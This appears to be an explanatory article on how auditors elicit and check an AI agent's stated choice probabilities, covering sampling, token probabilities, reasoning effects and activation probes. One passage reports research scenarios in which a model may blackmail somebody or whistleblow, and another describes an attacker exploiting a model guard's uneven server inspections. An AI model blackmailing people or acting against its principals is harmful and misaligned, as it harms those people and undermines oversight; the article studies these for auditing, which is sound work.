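# Asking an AI agent for its choice probabilities: how to elicit them and how faithful they are

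## The decision distribution and why auditors want it written down

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent might query a database, book a ticket or edit a file, then read the result and choose again. Because language models produce text by random sampling, the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Each decision therefore has a set of probabilities, which describe how often the agent would choose each action, such as searching or paying, if someone could replay that moment many times.

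Auditors usually can't see those probabilities. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text (a token), but companies that sell access to models may withhold these numbers. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error that OpenAI's interface returns for its GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which scores agents' actions by their token probabilities, can run its full audit only on models whose weights anyone can download. Auditors therefore ask the agent to write out its options with a probability beside each, which works through any interface that accepts a prompt.

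However, the agent's list of probabilities is text from the same model, and it need not match what the agent does. Few studies have directly checked such lists against an agent's choices. Much of the related evidence concerns a model's beliefs about the world, its descriptions of other people, or its ability to pick at random on request. A model could do well on any of these and still misreport its own choice probabilities.

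### One step, and two distributions

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a convenient notation for an agent's decisions. Its method hides an identifier in the agent's sequence of choices, which requires a probability list at every step. At step t, the agent receives an observation, such as a user's message or a tool's output, in addition to the history of what it has seen and done. It picks one option from a finite candidate set, then executes it by filling in the details. For example, it might choose "Pay" and then fill in the amount and the card. The probability list covers only the choice, so an agent with a perfectly accurate list can still pay the wrong amount.

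"Situation" here means the text the model is given. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) assumes that the agent never observes the true state of the world, such as the contents of a database, and that its policy is a function of the conversation history. If the database is identical at two moments but the messages are worded differently, the agent is in two different situations and may have different probabilities in each.

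Huang and colleagues write the agent's real choice probabilities as

$$P^*_t(\cdot) = \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t)$$

where o is the observation, h the history and π the policy that the model's parameters θ produce. They call this distribution latent: they assume that it exists and that the ordinary agent draws its choices from it, but nobody sees it. Asking yields an explicit list P, which they treat as an estimate. From here on, P* is the true distribution and P the elicited list.

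The paper's worked example is an agent at step 7 of buying a ticket for a user who wants a window seat and has a budget of 300 dollars. The agent has just run Search and then Book. The list was invented to illustrate the method's arithmetic and includes no P*, so the table adds an invented one for an agent that is actually much more likely to search than the list indicates.

| Candidate | Elicited list P | True distribution P* (invented) | P minus P* |
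|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Book | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Pay | 0.15 | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| Check-in | 0.12 | 0.03 | +0.09 |
| Modify | 0.08 | 0.01 | +0.07 |

P* is a property of the whole agent as its owner runs it, including its settings. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) describes agents that call the model several times at each step and take the most common answer. If a single call follows the probabilities in the P* column, an agent that takes the most common answer from eight such calls will search more than nine times in ten, and that higher figure is its true probability of searching.

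### What an auditor would do with the numbers

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing as reconstructing an agent's behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The evidence is a protected record of what happened, including retries, approvals, handovers between agents, and tool calls with their arguments. Such a record holds only one sampled choice per step. If the log shows that the ticket agent searched, it looks the same whether the agent would search 40 times in 100 or 99 times in 100, and it doesn't show that the agent would have modified the booking one time in 100. These probabilities matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to let the agent serve a million customers, though they hardly matter for settling a dispute over a past action.

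Some statistical audits require the agent's choice probabilities as an input. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, estimate how well a new agent would perform from the logs of a similar system, such as its older version, plus a limited number of fresh trials. Their method gives a logged result more weight if the new agent would encounter that situation and take that action more often than the logged agent did. It aims the fresh trials at "audit blind spots", the combinations of situation and action that the new agent visits often and the logs barely cover. Both steps require the new agent's action probabilities in each situation, which Li and colleagues assume the auditor knows. Their experiments use a grid world, a simulated lunar lander and driving logs. An auditor of a language-model agent behind a closed interface does not have these probabilities,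 and a list elicited from the agent is the obvious substitute.

### When the model reasons first

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and this complicates P*. Call the situation x, the reasoning z and the action a. Then

$$P^*(a \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might have produced, each weighted by its probability. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use this sum for answers to mathematics and coding problems, and *LeAct* (2026) splits the probability of a game move in the same way.

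Invented numbers for the ticket agent illustrate the formula. In three-quarters of runs, the agent considers whether a cheaper seat exists, and then searches with probability 0.9. In the rest, it reasons that the booking stands, and searches with probability 0.1. The true probability of Search is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. But by the time the agent acts, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which thought came up, so a list written at that point could correctly report 0.9 and still miss P* by twenty points. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines this changing quantity exactly as the distribution over final answers given the reasoning so far, summed over all the ways the reasoning might continue. It equals P* before any reasoning and shifts as the reasoning proceeds.

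An agent's reasoning can change what it chooses. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small Qwen models a file system in which background events kept locking and unlocking files. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% when it reasoned. When the researchers pasted in reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent followed that reasoning even when it contradicted the agent's own history. If an auditor turns reasoning off to get a list of choice probabilities quickly, the list may therefore not describe how the agent chooses when it reasons.

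Stated probabilities also vary with the reasoning that precedes them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. The questions concerned beliefs about the world (whether a player is the werewolf, whether a patient has kidney disease), so the figure may not apply to an agent's account of its own choices. It is still a reason to distrust a list of probabilities from a single run.

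### Describing a choice or replacing it

A list can sit beside an agent that chooses for itself. The agent picks as it always did, and the list is a description of it, right or wrong. Alternatively, a program can take the list, draw an action from it at random, and hand that action back for execution. The list has then become the decision rule. Left to itself, the ticket agent of the table checks in 3 times in 100; with a program drawing from its list, it checks in 12 times in 100. (The draw in the worked example does land on Check-in, straight after Book and with no payment in the history shown.)

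AgentMark replaces the agent's own choice with a sampler that picks each action with the probability the list gives. Huang and colleagues call it distribution-preserving for this reason, and they define that guarantee with respect to P, the listed distribution. If the agent would have searched 70 times in 100 but the list gives searching a probability of 0.40, the sampler chooses to search 40 times in 100 and the guarantee still holds in full. The guarantee covers only the step from list to action, so it can't ensure that the list matches how the agent would have acted.

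Related systems use similar lists. In *Agent Guide* (2025), AgentMark's forerunner, the model might write 0.4 for bookmarking a post, 0.3 for tagging it and 0.3 for liking it, and a program biases these numbers before sampling an action. *MemMark* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory. The model gives several plausible answers with self-reported preference weights, and the memory system receives only the one the program selects.

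Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compute a distribution instead of asking the model for one. Their program scores the text of each action by its average log-probability per token and rescales the scores into a distribution, from which the agent draws. They state that they do not claim a match with the model's true choice probabilities, and their experiments don't need one because the constructed distribution is the agent's policy. But someone who later finds such a distribution in a log could mistake it for a record of how the model would have chosen by itself.

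### Beliefs and best moves are something else

The ticket agent may estimate a 10% chance of finding a cheaper window seat. That is a belief about the world, and no probability in P* has to equal it. Given that belief, the best choice might always be to pay immediately, even though the agent keeps searching 70 times in 100.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) tests a Claude model's beliefs separately from its choices, using a coding agent's simulated world with 46 reachable states. The model read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes. A planning algorithm using those estimates needed 29.94 minutes per task, the same as with the true probabilities, so the beliefs were good enough to plan with. When the model chose the moves itself, it needed 32.96 minutes with quick judgments and 32.21 after reasoning. Its choices matched the plan from the true probabilities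 in only 54% and 59% of states, respectively. Claude had also written the simulated world, including its probabilities, which may have made them unusually easy to estimate.

How closely decisions follow beliefs seems to vary with the model and the task. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that the models hardly changed how often they declined to answer, although their stated confidence was informative. Smolin and Wilder found a much tighter link in the most capable models they tested, where one stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all of a model's other answers. Even with a link that tight, an auditor couldn't read the belief as a choice probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets two conditions for a stated belief to describe how an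 agent decides. The belief must contain all the agent's decision-relevant information about the unknowns, and the agent's choice probabilities must shift systematically with the belief. If an agent pays whenever it thinks a cheaper seat is less than 50% likely, it meets the second condition, but its probability of paying is always 0 or 1.

### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the ticket table the differences add up to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30. This is also the largest error in the probability that the list gives for any event, in this case the event that the agent searches. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and an auditor can interpret it without training in statistics.

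KL divergence measures how badly the list predicts the agent's actual draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P) = \sum_a P^*(a)\,\ln\frac{P^*(a)}{P(a)} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Over ten independent replays of this step, 0.23 nats each adds up to 2.3, so the true distribution typically makes the observed choices about ten times as probable as the list does. Swapping P and P* changes the figure per replay from 0.23 to 0.30 nats.

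KL divergence also becomes infinite when the agent's stated list gives zero probability to an action it sometimes takes. Suppose the agent had rounded Modify down to 0 and moved its 0.08 to Search. Total variation distance would improve from 0.30 to 0.23, but KL divergence would be infinite, because the agent does modify bookings one time in 100. Whether that is a flaw or a reason to use KL divergence depends on how much the auditor cares about rare actions.

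Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity. It averages the two distributions, computes the KL divergence from each one to that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The value is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds one bit (0.69 nats). For the ticket table it is about 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits.

### Fidelity, repeatability and reactivity

Fidelity is how close the elicited list is to the true distribution, while repeatability is how close two lists from the same situation are to each other. If an agent wrote the ticket list identically every time, it would have perfect repeatability, but its probability for Search would still be off by 30 percentage points.

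People can easily mistake repeatability for faithfulness, since repeatability is much easier to measure. Huang and colleagues compared lists across repeated runs and found an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, which they describe as "highly consistent". By later steps the runs have branched into different histories, so the higher overall figures (0.18 and 0.46) also reflect real differences in situation. Even 0.07 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two columns of the ticket table differ by about that much. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which has models write out probabilities for travellers' destinations, explicitly separates the two. It justifies using written lists because it studies reproducibility and structural consistency, and it does not study calibration to ground truth.

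Reactivity is a change in the agent's choices caused by asking for its probabilities. If it occurs, even a perfectly accurate list of probabilities may describe how the agent chooses when questioned, not how it chooses in normal use. The term comes from psychology, where *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* describes mixed evidence on whether rating one's confidence alters one's decisions. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, traced the effect in their participants to the word "confident" in the question, and rewording the question removed the effect.

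There is only weak evidence that asking an agent for probabilities may change how well it performs. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Huang and colleagues' agent completed 83.1% of the standard tasks without the request and 89.5% with it. They suggest that the request encourages more structured deliberation. But the agent that wasn't asked for probabilities also took its top option each time, so the difference may not be due to the request alone. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the gap nearly vanished (59.6% against 59.9%). *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cleaner test, though of requests for confidence in answers. Dropping the request left accuracy unchanged. It slightly shifted the internal probabilities of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and made no significant difference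 to those of instruction-tuned models.

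## Measuring the true distribution by repeated runs and token probabilities

To judge how far the ticket agent's list is from its true distribution, P*, an auditor has to measure P*. The auditor can put the agent in the same situation many times and count its choices, which works with any agent that accepts a prompt. If the interface reveals token probabilities, the auditor can also read each candidate's probability directly. This takes far fewer runs and has no sampling error, but if the agent reasons before it acts, a single reading no longer describes P*.

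### Counting fresh runs

To count choices, the auditor saves everything the model receives (instructions, tool descriptions, history and latest observation) and starts each run as a new conversation from that same text, with the owner's deployment settings. A run can stop as soon as the agent names an action, because P* covers only the choice. The tool never has to execute, so no tickets are bought.

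Each run needs a new conversation because a model's earlier picks affect its later ones. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits with its previous digits in the prompt, and it tended to jump away from the digit it had just given. That experiment tested randomising on request, but runs counted within any one long conversation may also not be independent.

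Copying the deployment settings is easy for the agent's owner but harder for an outsider because, as Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?*, commercial providers do not disclose all their sampler settings. An auditor also needs a rule for replies that name no valid action. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, discard such replies and generate again, while Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count them under a separate null answer. The auditor should do what the deployed software does, discarding these replies if the software retries after a malformed tool call and counting "no action" as a candidate with its own probability if it gives up.

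The counts come with a margin of error. If the agent picks an action with probability p, the conventional 95% margin on its share of n independent runs is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a probability near one half, 120 runs give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many runs. Foster uses 120 runs for commercial models to limit the cost of calling them, and 480 for models that run on local hardware, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points.

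Rare actions are harder to measure. The ticket agent modifies a booking one time in 100, and 120 runs would miss this about 30% of the time (0.99 to the power 120). If an action never occurs in n runs, the auditor can still put an upper bound on its rate. An action with probability p is absent from all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. If the action never occurs in 120 runs, the auditor can therefore rule out rates above about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without the action.

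In a test by Gu and colleagues, the rare action is the one that matters. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting each with equal probability, and made 1,024 independent calls. An attacker who knows the inspection rates targets the least inspected server, and succeeds 75% of the time against a guard that inspects evenly. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro the success rate was 99.9%, so the model inspected one server about once in 1,024 calls. An audit of 120 runs would probably have included no inspections of that server, and could not have ruled out a rate of 2%.

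The sample also has to grow with the number of candidates. With K candidates, the average total variation distance between the counted distribution and the true one is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{n}}$$

so for a fixed accuracy the number of runs rises in proportion to K − 1. When the agent spreads its choices evenly, the actual average is about four-fifths of this bound, and it is lower still when one action dominates.

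| Runs | 95% margin near one half | Highest plausible rate of an action never seen | Average total variation error, 5 candidates (at most) | Average total variation error, 50 candidates (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.5 points | 17% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 120 | 8.9 points | 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 480 | 4.5 points | 0.6% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 3.1 points | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 0.03% | 0.01 | 0.035 |

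Because of this error, even if the ticket agent wrote down its true distribution exactly, its list would still differ from the counts of 120 runs by about 0.05 in total variation. A measured distance of 0.06 is therefore almost no evidence that the list is unfaithful. An agent with 50 tools can look unfaithful just because the auditor ran it too few times.

### Order and labels

More runs do not help if the auditor pools runs from different situations. Foster's experiment shows this most clearly. The models played matching pennies, a game in which two players simultaneously choose between two actions. The Row player earns more when the choices match, and the Column player earns more when they differ. When Row plays Top and Column plays Left, which is one of the two matches, Row's prize is k times a base prize. At k = 2 the game is symmetric, so the payoffs give Row no reason to prefer Top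 to Bottom.

The prompt names the actions only by neutral letters. Foster wrote each problem in 12 versions, using three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigning the letters to the actions both ways, and listing the actions in both orders. Foster gave each version to each locally run model 40 times at each of three base prizes.

In the Row role at k = 2 with reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster's design lists Top first in half the prompts, so the model chose Top half the time, as a player tossing a fair coin would on average, without mixing at all. Qwen3.8 27B chose the first-listed action in 1,432 replies and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438. The three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

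If an auditor had asked Gemma for its probabilities and it had written 0.5 and 0.5, the answer would have looked perfect when compared with the pooled counts. But the true distribution for any single prompt is 1 and 0, so the answer would have been wrong by 0.50 in total variation on each prompt.

The label letters also affect choices, mostly when the models answer at once without reasoning. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F. Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often under Z than under W, but it took the first-listed action 49.9% of the time, so a check that varied only the order would have missed the letter bias. A single wording can also produce very different choices from all the others. At k = 8 and a base prize of 100 dollars, Gemma, answering immediately, chose Top in 90 to 100% of replies under eleven of the wordings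 but in 17.5% under the twelfth, where Top was labelled F and listed second. A reader could not detect this exception from the pooled figure of 92.3%.

An auditor should therefore vary order and wording, and report each version separately. If the software shuffles the tool list before every call, the average over orders is the probability that users face. If the list always appears in one order, only the counts from that order estimate P*, and the other orders show how sensitive the choice is to order.

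Tool choices in agents have the same problem. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services, and wrote 100 user requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. They then calculated the total variation distance between the model's choices and an even split, once across tools and once across list positions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.25 on tools and 0.50 on positions, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.33 and 0.42. The overall bias score, which averages the two distances, is 0.377 for both models, although DeepSeek's bias is much more about position, which randomising the list can counteract.

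Those shares still pool 100 different requests. A model that always picks one weather service for questions about rain and another for questions about wind would appear to choose between them at random. *BiasBusters* therefore measures an agent's average choices over a workload. Estimating P* for a single step would require running the same request repeatedly.

### Reading token probabilities

At each position in its output a language model assigns a score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. If each candidate action is a single token, and the model is about to write it, an auditor can take the candidates' scores w and turn them into a distribution:

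$$P(a)=\frac{e^{w_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{w_b/T}}$$

Here the sum runs over the candidates only, and T is the sampling temperature. Flint and colleagues use this method with agents that repeatedly choose between two words and earn points when their choices match. The prompt makes the model give its answer before its reason, so the choice always falls at a known position. They read the scores for the two words at that position, renormalise them, and store the resulting probabilities for every possible memory of past rounds.

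They also checked the calculated probabilities against counts from 1,000 generated answers in each of 64 memory states, with Microsoft's Phi-4 choosing between "his" and "her". The two differed at the 5% significance level in four states. Chance alone would produce about three such differences, so the agreement is about as good as the test could show. The check covers one model and one pair of words, in a task where the model predicts what "Player 1" should do and that prediction becomes the player's move.

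When reading token probabilities works, one call to the model gives a probability of 0.0001 as easily as one of 0.5. Estimating the smaller probability by counting outcomes would take tens of thousands of runs.

Renormalising can mislead when the candidate actions cover only part of the next-token probability. Suppose the ticket agent's five candidates have a total probability of 0.60, of which "Search" has 0.42. Dividing gives Search 0.70. The remaining 0.40 is the probability that the reply begins with something else, perhaps "I" or "Let", and the agent may choose differently in those replies. An auditor should therefore record the candidates' total probability before renormalising. The readout is probably sound if that total is close to 1, but at 0.60 it describes only the replies that start with an action's name.

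The calculation must also use the same sampling settings as the deployed agent. A 70–30 split at temperature 1 becomes 84–16 at temperature 0.5, the setting Flint and colleagues use. Settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens can reduce a small probability to zero.

Most tool names are longer than one token. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", which share a first token, so the first token can't tell them apart. The remedy is to multiply the probabilities along the whole name. Take an agent that begins with "search" with probability 0.6 and then continues with "flights" four times in five and "hotels" one time in five, and that otherwise writes "book":

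| Action | First token | Rest of name | Probability | From the average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search flights | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| search hotels | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| book | 0.4 | none | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The last column uses the kind of score from which Rahaman and colleagues construct their agents' policy. Averaging over tokens keeps long names from being penalized for their length, which is reasonable for designing a policy. But it is the wrong way to measure choice probabilities, and here it doubles the calculated probability of searching for hotels. Flint and colleagues note that several token sequences can spell the same string. A full calculation adds up the probabilities of all these sequences.

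Foster's results show that letter labels themselves affect an agent's choice, so labeling the actions A, B and C and reading the probability of each letter does not measure the preference among actions alone. An agent choosing among letters is also in a different situation from one choosing among tool names. Rotating the letters across the actions and averaging the results removes the labels' effect from the average, but again leaves the auditor with a pooled figure.

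Auditors can't get token probabilities at all from some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Other interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so a rare action may be missing. A related open model isn't a safe substitute for the deployed one. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit without prior reasoning, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B put 69% of its probability on the digit 3. The base version, which hasn't been trained to be an assistant, gave each digit between 6% and 14%.

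### When reasoning comes before the choice

Token probabilities are hardest to use when a model reasons before it answers. Gu and colleagues chose not to read them after the model had finished thinking, because by then it may have settled on an answer. The probabilities would then describe only that line of thought, as with the ticket agent's 0.9 or 0.1 for Search.

Switching the reasoning off doesn't solve this. Foster's appendix gives results with reasoning on and off for each wording. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 4's Row replies that chose Top at a base prize of 100 dollars. Each percentage is based on 240 replies.

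| Prize multiplier | Mode | Top listed first | Top listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | Immediate | 100 | 0 |
| k = 2 | Reasoned | 100 | 0 |
| k = 4 | Immediate | 100 | 0 |
| k = 4 | Reasoned | 99.6 | 100 |
| k = 8 | Immediate | 100 | 84.6 |
| k = 8 | Reasoned | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The immediate answers are single tokens, sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, so these frequencies estimate the token probabilities. At k = 4 with Top listed second, an auditor who disabled reasoning and read the probabilities would get close to zero for Top. With reasoning, the agent chose Top in all 240 replies, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 1, the maximum. At k = 2 the distributions with and without reasoning agree perfectly, but the auditor could not tell from the token probabilities alone whether they agree in a given case.

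*STEP* (2026) partly addresses this by cutting off a model's existing reasoning after each step and reading the model's probabilities over a fixed set of answers. This needs one pass through the model per step and no new text. It tracks how the model's preference shifts within a single chain of reasoning, which is useful for spotting a late change. But each reading only gives the probabilities if the model answered at that point. P* also depends on how the reasoning could have continued and on the other chains the model could have produced.

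### Resampling the reasoning

The direct solution is to let the agent reason afresh in every run, as the counting method already does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is an inadequate basis for understanding a model's decision, so they sample many. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They ran every prompt 100 times and kept the eight whose answers varied. Across those eight, the model said yes 46% of the time on average. An auditor who read only one chain of reasoning about one of these candidates would have seen an argument for yes or for no, but could not have told how often the model reached the opposite answer.

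They also restart the reasoning from the middle. In scenarios where a model may blackmail somebody, they keep the text up to a given sentence, generate the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence. Inserting sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, cutting the rates to zero for some targets. An auditor who writes a few sentences by hand to cover the possible lines of thought may therefore be measuring how the model reacts to text it didn't generate.

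Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate how a model's answer distribution changes along a reasoning chain by sampling 16 continuations from each of a series of points 16 tokens apart. At the start, before any reasoning, the estimate is a count of answers over 16 runs, with a margin of error near 25 percentage points for an evenly split answer. That is precise enough for the averages over thousands of chains that they report, but far too imprecise for auditing one decision. Even with only 16 continuations per point, they say the analysis requires a lot of computation, and they list less demanding approximations as future work.

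An auditor with access to token probabilities can combine the methods. Sample m chains of reasoning, read the candidate probabilities at the end of each, and average them:

$$\hat P(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi(a\mid x,z_j)$$

This estimates P* without bias and never needs more runs than counting for the same precision. For the ticket agent, 120 chains would give a margin of about 6 points on Search, compared with 8 from counting. The advantage disappears if the reasoning always ends in a firm decision, because each reading is 0 or 1 and averaging them gives the same estimate as counting.

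For rare actions, it helps more to combine repeated runs and token probabilities in a different way. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for single tokens that change the outcome of a reply, instead of reading the final answer's token probabilities or resampling whole replies. At each position, the method tries the likely alternatives to the token the model wrote, generates several completions from each, and weights the outcomes by the alternatives' probabilities. So if the ticket agent modifies a booking mainly after an unlikely opening thought, the auditor can force that opening, measure how often a modification follows, and multiply that share by the opening's probability, instead of waiting hundreds of runs for the opening to occur. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) estimate that the full procedure takes on the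 order of millions of tokens to analyse one reply.

### Predicting the distribution from activations

Resampling takes many runs, so Zur and colleagues tried to predict the outcome distribution from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, using a simple formula called a linear probe. For Llama 3.2 3B on ten algebra word problems, the probe's predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.11 from the resampled distributions (lower is closer), compared with 0.85 for always assigning all the probability to the most likely answer.

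A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, scored 0.19 on the same text. So most of the information the probe uses is available from the written reasoning, and Llama's own activations add a little more. However, Zur and colleagues tested the probe on held-out positions within the same ten problems, which is much easier than predicting the distribution for a new problem.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies the case closest to an agent's choice of action. It used probes to predict from the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, whether the model would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every tool call ranks above every non-call. Pushing the activations along the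 direction that separates calls from non-calls flipped up to 79% of decisions, so the signal seems to influence the choice as well as predict it.

The score shows only how well the probe ranks examples, so it doesn't measure P*. Each example had one recorded decision, and a probe could rank examples almost perfectly if the models were nearly certain in most of them. Nobody reran the cases where the probe gave 0.7 to see whether the model called the tool 70 times in 100.

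Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on rates from repeated runs, though these were rates of correct answers to mathematics problems, not of chosen actions. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.64 for two Qwen mathematics models. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. One plausible reason is that with longer reasoning, the model works out more after the probe has taken its reading. But GPT-OSS had only five runs per problem, against 50 for the Qwen models. Five runs can't separate a success rate of 0.90 from one of 0.98, so some of the fall may be due to noise in the measured rates.

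*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used 500,000 prompts, with four sampled answers each, to train predictors of the spread of Qwen3.5-9B's answer activations before the model writes anything. On new prompts of the same kind, the better of the paper's two distribution models ranked prompts by variability with a correlation of 0.83. On two unfamiliar datasets, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.68. The forecasts also overestimated the spread by 30 to 96%, depending on the dataset and method. The output is a distribution over averaged activations, so an auditor would need another probe to turn it into action probabilities. According to the paper, what the predictor learns is specific to the decoding rule and the chat template, among other things, so a change to the agent's settings could invalidate it.

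All these probes are trained on sampled runs, so they can extend a set of counts to new situations but can't replace the sampling. They also need access to the model's internals. He and Jiralerspong found that activations from the older Qwen2.5 predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 nearly as well as those models' own activations did, which suggests that an open model might one day help to forecast a closed one. But training the predictor still required answer activations from the target model, which an auditor doesn't have for an agent behind a closed interface.

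## Asking the agent to write a probability list

A written list can need only one call to the model, while counting choices may take hundreds. The auditor gives the agent its saved conversation, names the candidates, asks for a probability beside each, and uses a program to turn the reply into numbers. The wording, the format and the program can each change the result, and researchers have chosen them quite differently.

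### Three prompts, three questions

Huang and colleagues print the prompts that AgentMark uses in ALFWorld, ToolBench and OASIS, a simulated social network. In all three, the agent must answer in JSON, a text format that pairs each label with a value, and its probabilities must sum to 1. The prompts differ in most other respects.

| | ALFWorld | ToolBench | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Expert household agent | Tool-use agent | Social media user with a given profile |
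| Request | "assign probabilities to each action" | Weights, defined as "probabilities for EVERY candidate tool" | "estimate the probability of performing each action" |
| Before the list | A written analysis of the situation | A short thought | Nothing |
| Contents of the list | A probability for the available commands | A weight and the arguments for every tool, including "Finish" | A probability for the site's actions |

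The ALFWorld prompt also contains a recipe for each kind of chore. To heat an object, for instance, the agent should find it, take it, go to the microwave, heat it and carry it to its destination. After reading this, the model is probably rating how well each command fits the recipe's next step, which amounts to recommending an action. The ToolBench weights could be recommendations too, and the instruction to fill in the final answer "when you choose Finish" presupposes that the model has already chosen. Only the OASIS wording is plainly a request for a prediction of what the agent will do, though that agent is a character whose profile the prompt supplies.

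These questions can have different correct answers. If the ticket agent gives Search a 60% chance of being the best next step, and always takes the step it thinks best, it searches every time, so its probability of choosing Search is 1. Both 0.60 and 1 fit the JSON format, so an auditor can't tell from the list which question the model answered.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, gave two agents half of a maze map each and had them take turns sending each other probabilities for the next move. They judged the probabilities by whether the moves were correct, so moves given 0.7 should be correct 70% of the time. They also built messages by sampling ten replies and counting how often each move appeared. These counts were better calibrated than the written probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but worse for GPT-5.4-nano. For measuring choices, though,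 the counts are the better guide for both models. An agent that takes the same wrong move ten times out of ten is overconfident about the maze, but its probability of taking that move is high.

Another problem is that the OASIS prompt tells the model to choose "some actions", so a user might like a post and repost it in the same step. If the user likes something in 60% of steps and reposts in 50%, those figures can't both appear in a list that must total 1.

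An auditor who wants P* could ask the agent how many times in 100 it would take each action next if someone reran the conversation from this point. This wording describes the right quantity, but none of these studies tests whether it produces better lists.

The position of the list also matters. In ALFWorld and ToolBench, the model writes some reasoning before the list, so even an accurate list may put the ticket agent's probability of Search at 0.9 or 0.1, depending on that reasoning, instead of 0.70. The OASIS prompt avoids this by allowing no text besides the list, but the model then has to predict where its reasoning would lead.

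### One list, several lists or a run of picks

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) request three lists for each survey question and average them. Averaging makes sense when an agent reasons afresh before each list. If each of the ticket agent's lists gives the correct probabilities for the reasoning that preceded it, their average approaches the true 0.70 for Search as the number of lists grows.

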